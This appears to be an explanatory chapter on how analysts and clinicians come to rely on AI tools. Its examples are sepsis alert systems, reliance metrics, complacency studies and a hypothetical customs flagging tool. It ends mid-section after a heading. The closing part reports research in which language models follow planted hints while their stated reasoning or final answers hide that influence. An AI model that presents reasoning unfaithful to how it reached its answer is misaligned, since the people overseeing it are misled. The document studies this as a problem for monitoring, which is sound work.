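Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in November 2018, after an earlier alert system had failed. The earlier system produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. Sepsis Watch uses deep learning to estimate which emergency patients are developing sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that front-line doctors proposed the project, and that the hospital judged such proposals mainly by the importance of the problem rather than the novelty of the technology.

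The doctors changed what the developers built because they believed that most failures happened after somebody had recognised sepsis, when staff did not complete the tests and treatments due over the next few hours. Much of the software therefore tracks whether staff have completed each step. A customs agency might similarly learn that its analysts already suspect the right ships but their requests reach the boarding team too late.

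Clinicians also had to decide what the model should count as sepsis, because medicine has no single accepted definition and experts often disagree about the same patient. They chose measurable criteria in line with the government's standard for sepsis care. Customs analysts would face similar choices. If they count a ship as a smuggling case whenever officers find a few undeclared cartons of cigarettes in a cabin, the tool may learn to detect minor violations rather than serious smuggling.

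The clinicians also decided who would receive the alerts. A specialist nurse reviews them on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, so doctors don't get more pop-ups.

They were willing to give up interpretability for better performance, partly because the recommended treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever caused it. This reasoning does not apply well to the port. Officers search differently for drugs hidden in a hull than for undeclared cargo, so it helps them to know why a ship looks suspicious.

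This kind of involvement takes a lot of staff time. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the project took about 8,000 staff hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year, not counting students and other trainees. Some of that effort went into infrastructure that the hospital has since used for other models.

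### Running the tool silently

Sepsis Watch ran on live data for three months before anyone acted on its alerts. A silent period like this lets an agency measure error rates and test the systems and procedures around the model. Staff at Duke had to reconcile changes in how the hospital's records were formatted, which a test on old data would not have revealed. Clinical leaders also checked the alert threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay.

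The reviewers had instructions to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help. A port needs a similar rule for silent flags that look too serious to ignore. It should record those ships separately, because analysts' judgments of them are no longer independent of the tool.

The silent period also helps an agency choose a manageable number of alerts. Duke's team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. They set the threshold at a risk score of 60%, where only 20% of alerts were correct. As with the bulk carrier's 0.79, the displayed score was much higher than the actual chance that the alert was correct. This low precision was tolerable because a false alert usually required only a look at the patient's records and a telephone call.

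False flags do much more harm at the port. If 40 ships arrive each day and the tool flags 6.5% of them, as in the earlier example, analysts will receive two or three flags a day, but one boarding team can search only one of them. The agency should discover this during the silent period, when it can still raise the threshold or find another team, before analysts learn to ignore flags that nobody can act on.

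Comparing the tool with current practice is difficult without a silent period. The British government's *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* warns that defence researchers often cannot recruit enough analysts for a statistically sound experiment, and rarely know what would have happened had someone decided differently. During a silent period, the agency at least has two independent opinions about every ship, and it can learn a good deal by searching some of the ships on which the two disagree.

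### Training on failures as well as successes

At staff meetings, Duke's team presented patients the model had caught early and patients it had failed on. Sendak and colleagues found that hospital leaders wanted statistics, while front-line staff cared more about individual cases. Nurses practised on invented patients before the launch, and the team trained them one-to-one during their shifts for the first two weeks.

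The team also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels. It gives the model's test results and warns staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because nobody had trained or tested it there. It also states that the model gives no reasons for a high score, and explains when staff should stop using it, for example if performance falls because the patients have changed. A sheet for the customs tool could state that only 9% of the tool's flags on fishing boats are correct, and that it does not use repair logs.

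The team was less open in how they described Sepsis Watch. They called it a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in their communications or presentations, as part of an effort to respect doctors' authority. This may have prevented some pointless arguments, but an intelligence analyst has to describe her sources and methods, so she needs to know that a learned model produced the score.

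Sendak and colleagues say that, even with this preparation, staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but that they adjusted over time. The evidence comes from 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and records of how staff used the tool. The developers helped write both accounts, and neither measures whether patients did better.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says the hospital system has since doubled the share of patients who receive the recommended care within three hours. In the emergency department, about 51% of sepsis patients already received the three main items on time before the launch, so the doubling must refer to a different measure or group of patients. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the model's effect from that of the extra training, reminders and calls from nurses.

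### Relying on a model without understanding it

Another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), shows how people can come to rely on a model whose workings they don't know. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used it for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the machine learning. Some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did.

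One doctor said it was enough for clinicians to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that did data mining. That description is hardly more informative than "support vector machine", but the doctor had other reasons to use the alerts. Clinicians had watched TREWS work on many kinds of patient, and some had read how its developers tested it or heard colleagues recommend it. They could also question the developers and ask for changes, and, most importantly, they could examine the patient.

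TREWS's developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a measurable sign of organ trouble. This gave doctors something they could verify, but it shortened the advance warning somewhat. TREWS also starred the measurements that had contributed most to an alert, but clinicians had little time to explore features of this kind.

The customs analyst cannot look into the hold without ordering a search, so she would take longer to gain this sort of experience. The agency could help by showing her the results of every search, including random searches of ships she had cleared. Clinicians told Henry and colleagues that they might act on alerts before symptoms appeared if they had seen trial evidence, or had seen patients develop sepsis after someone dismissed an alert.

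Over two years, clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, whereas users of most alert systems respond to between 6% and 45%. The clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. Because they could also enter an evaluation to dismiss an alert, the 89% is a better measure of how often they paid attention to alerts than of how often they agreed with them.

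The interviews also can't establish that clinicians relied on TREWS appropriately. They were conducted with volunteers at one hospital, and the study lists an affiliation with Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would rely on the tool instead of thinking for themselves, and one said they had seen this happen.

Evidence that the alerts save lives is encouraging but incomplete. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a 3.3 percentage point difference in deaths between patients whose alerts clinicians acted on within three hours and those whose alerts were left unaddressed. But patients were not randomly assigned to a fast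 or slow response, and those who got a fast one may have had clearer symptoms or been on wards with more staff.

Hospitals have continued to adopt the system. Cleveland Clinic (2025) had it running in 13 hospitals by September 2025. The FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026 after finding it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market (*510(k) Premarket Notification*). CIDRAP says the system can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. Alerts that early may be the most valuable, but they will also be the hardest for a doctor to check at the bedside.

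### Starting with triage

Both sepsis tools help staff decide which patients to look at, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Senior British officials wanted a similar limit on AI in intelligence. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how analysts should present national security decision-makers with findings that rest partly on AI. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, published the study. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned it.

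The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election, using output from a fictional machine-learning classifier.

The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes. They would use its output to start an investigation or to decide what more information to collect, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. They were more willing to trust it when other sources agreed, particularly sources that a person could interpret. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models they could not interpret. A minority asked how the developers had trained and tested the classifier, or how it had performed in the past.

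Their distinction between events and causes makes sense for the bulk carrier. The analyst can check other receivers to see whether the ship's signal disappeared for ten hours. But to conclude that the captain was hiding a meeting with another vessel, she has to rule out a fault, a storm and pirates. Corroboration also has to be independent, because a second report of the silence adds little if it comes from the same receivers.

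The exercise was small, and the officials knew researchers were watching them. They were also judging a fictional tool with no track record, so some of their caution was sensible. People with technical knowledge dominated parts of the discussion, and one participant felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision.

Triage is a good first use because an analyst can check a false flag in a few minutes. But it can do harm if she stops looking at ships near the bottom of the list. The customs tool misses one in five smugglers overall, and half of the smugglers on fishing boats. At first, the agency could use the tool only to add ships to the list analysts draw up by their existing methods. It could let the tool remove ships once random searches have shown how many smugglers the tool misses.

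The agency can also limit who uses the tool at first. Duke began with one emergency department and a small group of nurses, whose feedback led to several changes after the first month. It expanded to two other hospitals after seven months. TREWS ran in a single emergency department for about four months before the rest of the hospital received it.

### Letting analysts adjust the score

Clinicians using TREWS valued being able to customise both its display and how readily it raised alerts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had shown that people abandon a model after seeing it err, and in 2018 they reported that giving people some control over the model's output could make them willing to use it again. In their first experiment, people predicted how well students had done on a mathematics test and earned more for greater accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical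 model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

In one experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, about 70% chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 points, compared with 47% of those who could make no changes. The groups that could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of their members used the model.

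People often make a good model's forecasts slightly worse when they adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if people would otherwise ignore the model, and a tight limit on adjustments keeps the loss of accuracy small. But their participants were unlikely to know anything important that the model didn't, whereas an analyst sometimes does.

Suppose the agency lets analysts adjust a ship's estimated chance of smuggling by up to five percentage points, and the analyst learns that customs officers emptied and sealed the bulk carrier's hold at the last port. She could lower the estimate only from 18% to 13%, which is still above the 10% threshold for a search, so she would have to recommend a pointless search. The agency could instead allow small adjustments freely and larger ones when the analyst records a specific fact that the tool has not counted. It should also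 keep the original score so that it can later check whether the adjustments helped.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Giving analysts control over a tool may make them more willing to use it, but it doesn't stop them from accepting the tool's mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people consider advice more carefully. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient in each meal to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75% of the meals.

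Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, with an explanation or a statement of how certain the AI was. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click to request it. Taken together, people facing these three obstacles followed wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw it immediately.

However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An agency that judged its software only by user satisfaction might therefore remove the feature that was protecting analysts from the tool's errors. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

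Deciding first also takes time. An analyst who spends five minutes judging each of 40 ships will need more than three hours a day. The agency could require a first judgement only for the two or three flagged ships, but she would then know that the tool had flagged them. Adding a few unflagged ships chosen at random would prevent this, and the judgements would still take less than half an hour a day.

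### Settling who answers for errors

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the people who write an intelligence assessment remain responsible for evaluating the error rates of any AI it relies on. This responsibility is fair only if analysts can obtain and understand those error rates. The study therefore proposes training for analysts and decision-makers, along with two arrangements that would spread the work.

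One approach is to present technical detail in layers. Anyone could read the assessment itself, and a technical annex would give more detail on the tool's performance and limits to readers who wanted it. An expert could also give decision-makers a short briefing before a high-stakes meeting. Analysts would reduce the test results to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency, and then combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence.

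Analysts would need to rate the customs tool separately for each kind of case, because its flags are far more reliable for container ships than for fishing boats. A single rating is convenient for a busy minister, but it would mislead readers about the tool's reliability.

The other proposal is formal accreditation. A central programme would check that AI systems met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that their known biases were documented. Each organisation would then approve a system for a specific problem, using a procedure that the programme had also accredited. The second check is essential because a system may not work as well in a new setting. Epic's model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients performed much worse in Michigan than the company's figures had suggested.

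Public guidance gives little sign that the UK government has adopted these ideas. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published almost a year after the study, defines seven ranges of probability and three levels of confidence, but it doesn't mention AI or include the standard wording about AI's limitations that Hughes and colleagues had recommended. The government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), published the same day, require analysts to reference their evidence fully so that others can audit a judgement. This would cover a machine-learning score, but analysts have to work out for themselves what a full reference to one contains. The agencies may have gone further in classified rules.

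Duke divided responsibility more concretely. Nurses could not diagnose sepsis based on an alert, and the emergency doctor made the final decision. The developers remained responsible for the software and kept a 55-inch screen in their office showing what the model was doing. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met every month to hear complaints and approve changes. The team also discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets.

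Nurses began reading each patient's records before telephoning the doctor so that they could answer questions about the case, which nobody had planned for. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output may not, and that someone has to do the work of getting from the output to the decision. At the port this work would fall to the analyst, and her managers should allow time for it.

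The customs agency could agree on a division like this before the first live flag:

| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The tool used another ship's tracking data | The team that maintains the data |
| Precision fell after an update that nobody had tested | The official who approved the update |
| The analyst passed on a flag without making the agreed checks | The analyst |
| The analyst made the checks, but the ship was clean | No individual; the agency expects some searches to find nothing |
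| A smuggler scored below the threshold and nobody looked further | The manager who set the threshold |

The fourth row will matter most to analysts, because about four in five searches of ships like the bulk carrier will find nothing. If the chief reprimands someone after the first fruitless search, analysts will learn to leave the tool's flags out of their recommendations, regardless of the written policy.

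## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Once the customs tool is in use, the agency will want to know whether analysts follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. A trust questionnaire and a count of how often analysts agree with the tool are the easiest evidence to collect, but both can produce high scores even when analysts accept the tool's mistakes.

### What questionnaires and usage counts miss

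In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems hallucinated and were weak at mathematics, yet relied on them heavily. They relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more, apparently because of social barriers to asking them.

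Researchers often measure reliance through behaviour, reporting the share of decisions that match the tool's advice or the share that people change after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed, and point out that neither accounts for whether the advice was right. Agreement can also overstate reliance, because an analyst who agrees with the tool on 90% of ships may have reached most of those conclusions before she saw a score.

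### Recording the judgement before and after

To find out what the tool changed, the agency has to know what the analyst would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people make a decision, see the advice, and then decide again. They set aside cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the tool or on themselves. The remaining cases yield two measures:

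correction rate = errors corrected after right advice ÷ all errors that met right advice

retention rate = right judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all right judgements that met wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose correctly between their own judgment and the AI's advice would score 1 on each.

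Suppose the agency picks 200 past arrivals that were hard to judge and that officers searched. An analyst calls each ship "smuggling" or "clean", sees the tool's answer, and decides again:

| Before she saw the tool's answer | Ships | What she then did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 130 | Kept her answer | 130 |
| Only the tool was right | 30 | Accepted 18 corrections | 18 |
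| Only the analyst was right | 10 | Kept 7 of her answers | 7 |
| Neither was right | 30 | Kept her answer | 0 |

Her correction rate is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6, and her retention rate is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. She was right about 140 ships (70%) on her own, and the tool was right about 160 (80%). Together they were right about 155 (77.5%). If she had always sided with whichever of them was right, the total would have been 170 (85%).

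### What each figure hides

The analyst's final answers matched the tool's on 181 of 200 ships, or 90.5%. This figure overstates her reliance on the tool, because her initial answers already matched on 160 of those ships. On the 40 ships where they differed, she went with the tool's answer 21 times.

The 77.5% shows that she did better with the tool than without it. It doesn't show that she would have done better still by copying the tool every time, or how she reached her total. Three very different analysts could all have been right about 155 ships:

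| Analyst | Corrections accepted | Right judgements kept | Ships right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 18 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 155 |
| A cautious one | 15 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 155 |
| A credulous one | 25 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 155 |

The cautious analyst needs reasons to accept more of the tool's corrections, but those reasons might do nothing for the credulous analyst, who needs help noticing the tool's mistakes.

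Each rate can also mislead on its own, since an analyst who accepts everything has a perfect correction rate and one who ignores the tool has a perfect retention rate. It helps to compare how often an analyst accepts right advice with how often she accepts wrong advice. This analyst accepted 60% of the right advice that contradicted her and 30% of the wrong advice, so she could tell them apart to some extent. If she had tossed a coin, she would have accepted about half of each.

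The retention rate is based on only ten ships, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. The rates also leave out the 30 ships that both she and the tool got wrong, where better reliance could not have helped. And they count all errors equally, although the agency considers a missed smuggler nine times as bad as a wasted search. If eight of the 12 corrections she refused were flags on smugglers and four were all-clears for innocent ships, the harm equals 76 wasted searches. With four flags and eight all-clears, it equals 44. The agency should therefore calculate the rates separately for flags and all-clears.

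### An experiment with a support vector machine

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A support vector machine advised them. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the advice.

Without these explanations, people had a correction rate of 30% and a retention rate of 72%. With them, the correction rate rose to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, and the retention rate was 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people also rejected about 70% of right advice, so they were mostly sticking to their first answers. People who saw the explanations were somewhat better at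 telling right advice from wrong, accepting 39% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice.

People who trusted the adviser more corrected more of their errors but kept fewer of their right judgements. A rise in trust scores could therefore accompany better or worse reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples produced a higher correction rate than explanations based on features alone, but a lower retention rate than no explanation. Someone who measured only one rate could have judged the examples helpful or harmful, depending on which rate it was.

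Asking for a first answer also changes people's behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people less inclined to accept advice, as Buçinca and colleagues had found, and that this may explain the low correction rates in their own study. An agency whose analysts normally see the score at once could have some analysts judge the test ships with the tool and others without it. Comparing the two groups would show how the tool affects accuracy in normal use, but not which individual judgements it changed.

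### The same behaviour under different definitions

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers disagree about what to measure. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, ten took what they call the traditional view, comparing the advice with the person's final decision and ignoring the initial one. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two took a "dominance" view, judging whether the technology's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful.

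The two methods give very different rates. On the traditional view, the analyst over-relied on the tool whenever both it and her final answer were wrong. This happened with 33 of the 40 ships the tool got wrong, so her over-reliance rate is 83%. By Schemmer and colleagues' method it is 30%, because the tool's wrong answers led her to abandon only three of her ten right ones. Her under-reliance rate is 7.5% on the traditional view, since she rejected 12 of the tool's 160 right answers, and 40% by the other method. A manager comparing two products' "over-reliance rates" needs to ask how each supplier calculated them.

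Most of the studies examined single sessions, so they show little about how reliance changes over months of use. Seven used simulated AI. Nearly all involved choices with one right answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that other measures may be needed for AI that writes text.

### Separating how much from when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. When the analyst and the tool disagreed, the tool was right 30 times out of 40. If she had no way to tell from a ship's file which of the tool's answers were wrong, she should have followed the tool every time. She would then have accepted ten wrong answers, which would count as over-reliance under the usual definition, even though she had no better policy.

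Guo and colleagues instead compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. The analyst did so in 21 out of 40. They divide the shortfall in a person's performance into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it on the wrong cases.

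If the files contained enough information to tell perfectly when the tool was right, the ideal analyst would side with it 30 times and be right about 170 ships. An analyst who sided with it only 21 times, but always when it was right, would be right about 130 + 21 + 10 = 161. The real analyst was right about 155, which is 15 fewer than the ideal. Nine of those 15 errors came from siding with the tool too rarely and six from siding with it at the wrong times.

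The two kinds of loss may need different remedies. Telling the analyst that the tool is right in three-quarters of their disagreements could reduce the first. To reduce the second, she needs to know where the tool tends to fail, such as on fishing boats.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it more often than was ideal, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was why explanations failed to improve results, but this accounted for little of the loss. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering their judgments. An agency should check whether its analysts could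 add much to a tool's performance before blaming them for failing to improve on it.

The method's weakness is that someone has to estimate what an ideal analyst could have known. The figure of 170 ships comes from hindsight, and the real limit lies somewhere between 160 and 170. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by treating each case's outcome as knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. With only 200 ships, the groups would be small and the lower estimate rough.

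### When the truth is late, missing or shaped by the tool

All these measures require ground truth, which can take a long time to arrive. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 breast cancers that were discovered after a screening examination had found nothing. The median delay was 239 days and the shortest was 98. A hospital that assessed its readers after three months would have counted all 18 examinations as correct. A customs agency can likewise expect some contraband to be found months later in a warehouse raid, so it should treat recent figures as provisional and recalculate them after a fixed delay.

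Hardly any passenger carries a bomb, so airports have too few real cases to measure how often screeners catch one. Many therefore use software that inserts prerecorded images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

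The images do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to assess 600 of them and found that 34% showed a badly placed object or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of objects among loose items in a tray and 8% for images of objects in bags. Screeners may therefore learn to recognize fake images instead of weapons.

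The customs agency could similarly add old cases with known outcomes to the analysts' queue, changing the names and dates. It should include some that the tool got wrong, because ordinary work has too few of these to give a reliable retention rate. The agency should tell analysts that it does this, and someone must remove each planted case before a boarding team sets out. For shipments of nuclear material, the agency would have to invent the cases, so it could test analysts only on smuggling methods its staff had thought of.

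The hardest problem arises when the tool's flags determine which facts anyone collects. Suppose an analyst thinks a ship is clean, the tool flags it, and she overrides the flag. Nobody searches the ship, and the database records it as clean. If the ship was in fact smuggling, her wrong decision to reject the flag is counted as a right judgement she kept. However many smugglers she misses this way, her measured correction rate on flags rises to 100%, and her retention rate looks better than it is.

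Such a database would miss cases in which a person wrongly dismisses a correct AI flag. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read each examination before a human reader did. The human readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had flagged. The researchers could identify those 13 mistaken dismissals because they knew which patients had cancer.

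Officers could fill this gap by searching a random sample of the ships that the tool flagged but analysts cleared. If they searched 20 out of 100 such ships and found smuggling on three, that would suggest that about 15 of the 100 were smuggling, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 5 to 36. The agency would need to pool many months of searches before judging any one analyst.

### Complacency with a reliable tool

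A good result at launch may not last. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who monitored automated systems or received advice from them. Like Lee and See, Parasuraman and Manzey found that busy people, experts as well as novices, stop checking automation properly. Simple practice did not fix this. People also acted on a system's wrong advice, or missed a problem because the system raised no alarm, even after training and instructions, and teams made the same errors.

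Newer studies have found similar results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to protect readers of brain scans from the AI's errors. In one set of readings, inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time when the AI marked false aneurysms. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time either way. But each group contributed only 30 readings, and a short test may be weak evidence about readers who have used the same tool every day for two years.

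Experienced doctors may also get worse at working without AI. According to The ASCO Post, a study followed 19 endoscopists in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that over-reliance was probably part of the reason, though Rogelberg (2025) calls this speculation. Patients or workloads may also have changed between the two periods.

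Analysts can become complacent even as their accuracy improves. If the customs analyst started accepting everything, her accuracy on the 200 ships would rise from 77.5% to 80%, while her retention rate fell from 0.7 to zero. A manager watching only accuracy would see an improvement, though nobody would be catching the tool's errors. Better warning signs are a falling retention rate on planted cases and analysts spending less time on the documents behind each flag.

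Handing the work back to people from time to time can prevent complacency, according to earlier experiments summarised in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. The agency could hide the scores for a random tenth of arrivals until analysts had made their decisions. This would keep analysts in practice and let the agency measure how well they still judged ships without the scores.

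### Restoring reliance after an error

A conspicuous mistake can have the opposite effect. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned a model after seeing it err. If the analyst became so wary that she accepted only six of the 30 corrections, she would judge 73% of the ships correctly, even if she kept all ten of her right judgements.

Stracuzzi and Speed report that explaining why an error happened seems to soften the reaction to it. For the customs tool, an explanation should include which other ships the fault could affect. If a broken receiver produced a false flag on a fishing boat, analysts have no reason to doubt flags on ships that other receivers tracked. The agency can check whether analysts understand this by comparing correction rates for ships tracked by the broken receiver with those for ships tracked by other receivers.

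Analysts can also better judge how much to rely on a tool if they see whether its past answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong in the early rounds. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, people followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot's record made no difference. The feedback mainly lowered reliance on the unreliable chatbot, so it may be slower to restore trust in a good tool that an analyst has already given up on.

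An analyst's trust score may not show when she has regained trust in a tool. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback while an automated aid's reliability changed. Their reported trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes. An agency should therefore fix obvious faults before launch and judge any recovery in trust by what analysts do.

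Persuading analysts to rely more on a tool is a risky remedy for under-reliance, because it can also make them accept more wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance as much. An agency that tries this should watch the retention rate as closely as the correction rate.

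### When to withdraw the tool

The clearest sign of inappropriate reliance is that analysts do worse with the tool than without it on comparable ships. In the example, the tool corrected 18 of the analyst's errors and caused three new ones. If smugglers adapted until it corrected four and caused seven, she would make fewer errors without it. Schemmer and colleagues add that when people are more accurate than the AI on average and do no better with its help, there is a case on performance grounds for not using it.

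*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that an aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. The agency should not apply this threshold to precision, because a search is worthwhile whenever the chance of smuggling is above 10%. For flagged fishing boats the chance is just under 10%, so the agency could withdraw the tool for those boats and keep it for the rest.

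If the analyst and the tool together keep doing worse than the tool alone, as they did on the 200 ships, the analyst's overrides may be the cause. The agency could first require analysts to record a specific fact to support each override, then check whether the overrides they still make are better.

It should also suspend the tool if an update or a change in the data has made the old test results irrelevant, or if random searches have stopped, so nobody can tell how many smugglers the tool misses. The tool can then run silently again until tests on new arrivals show that a repair worked.

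## When the tool writes its own reasons

The customs analyst's SVM gives her a number, and she has to find the reasons herself. Suppose the agency also buys an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. The assistant reads the bulk carrier's file and recommends a search, explaining that the ship went silent for ten hours and no repair or storm accounts for the gap. The analyst could have written this explanation herself, and she can pass it to her chief unchanged. But the assistant may have reached its recommendation in some other way.

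Suppose the file also contains an email in which the chief wrote that this ship "smells wrong". The assistant might recommend a search because of the email, then justify it with a paragraph about the silence. Every sentence could be true, but the chief would mistake his own hunch for a second opinion.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them do what they set out to do. Language models are very good at writing plausible text, so an analyst can infer almost nothing about whether an explanation is faithful from how well it is written.

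### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers supply a cause and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause, and a separate language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

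The hints changed 10,276 answers and were acknowledged in the reasoning for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly better. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% for hints from the professor and 35.5% for hints about an earlier answer. The last two kinds are the closest to the material in an agency's files, which record the opinions of senior people and the agency's previous position.

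These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A more lenient method, which mainly looked for keywords, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor. Apparently the models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as if it had been reached independently. An analyst who searched the assistant's reasoning for the chief's name might therefore find it and still not learn how much his opinion had affected the answer.

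She would learn even less from the final answer alone. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress mention of the hint in their answers. A simpler possibility is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for it.

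Some stated reasoning deserves more trust. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than other language models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared hints that gave the answer with hints that gave a calculation leading to it. Across eleven models, the reasoning remained informative when the model had to do the calculation to use the hint.

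If the assistant has to work out whether the bulk carrier could have reached a meeting point and returned within ten hours, it will probably write out the distances and speeds, which the analyst can check. But it doesn't need to work anything out to go along with the chief's email.

### When the hint is already in the file

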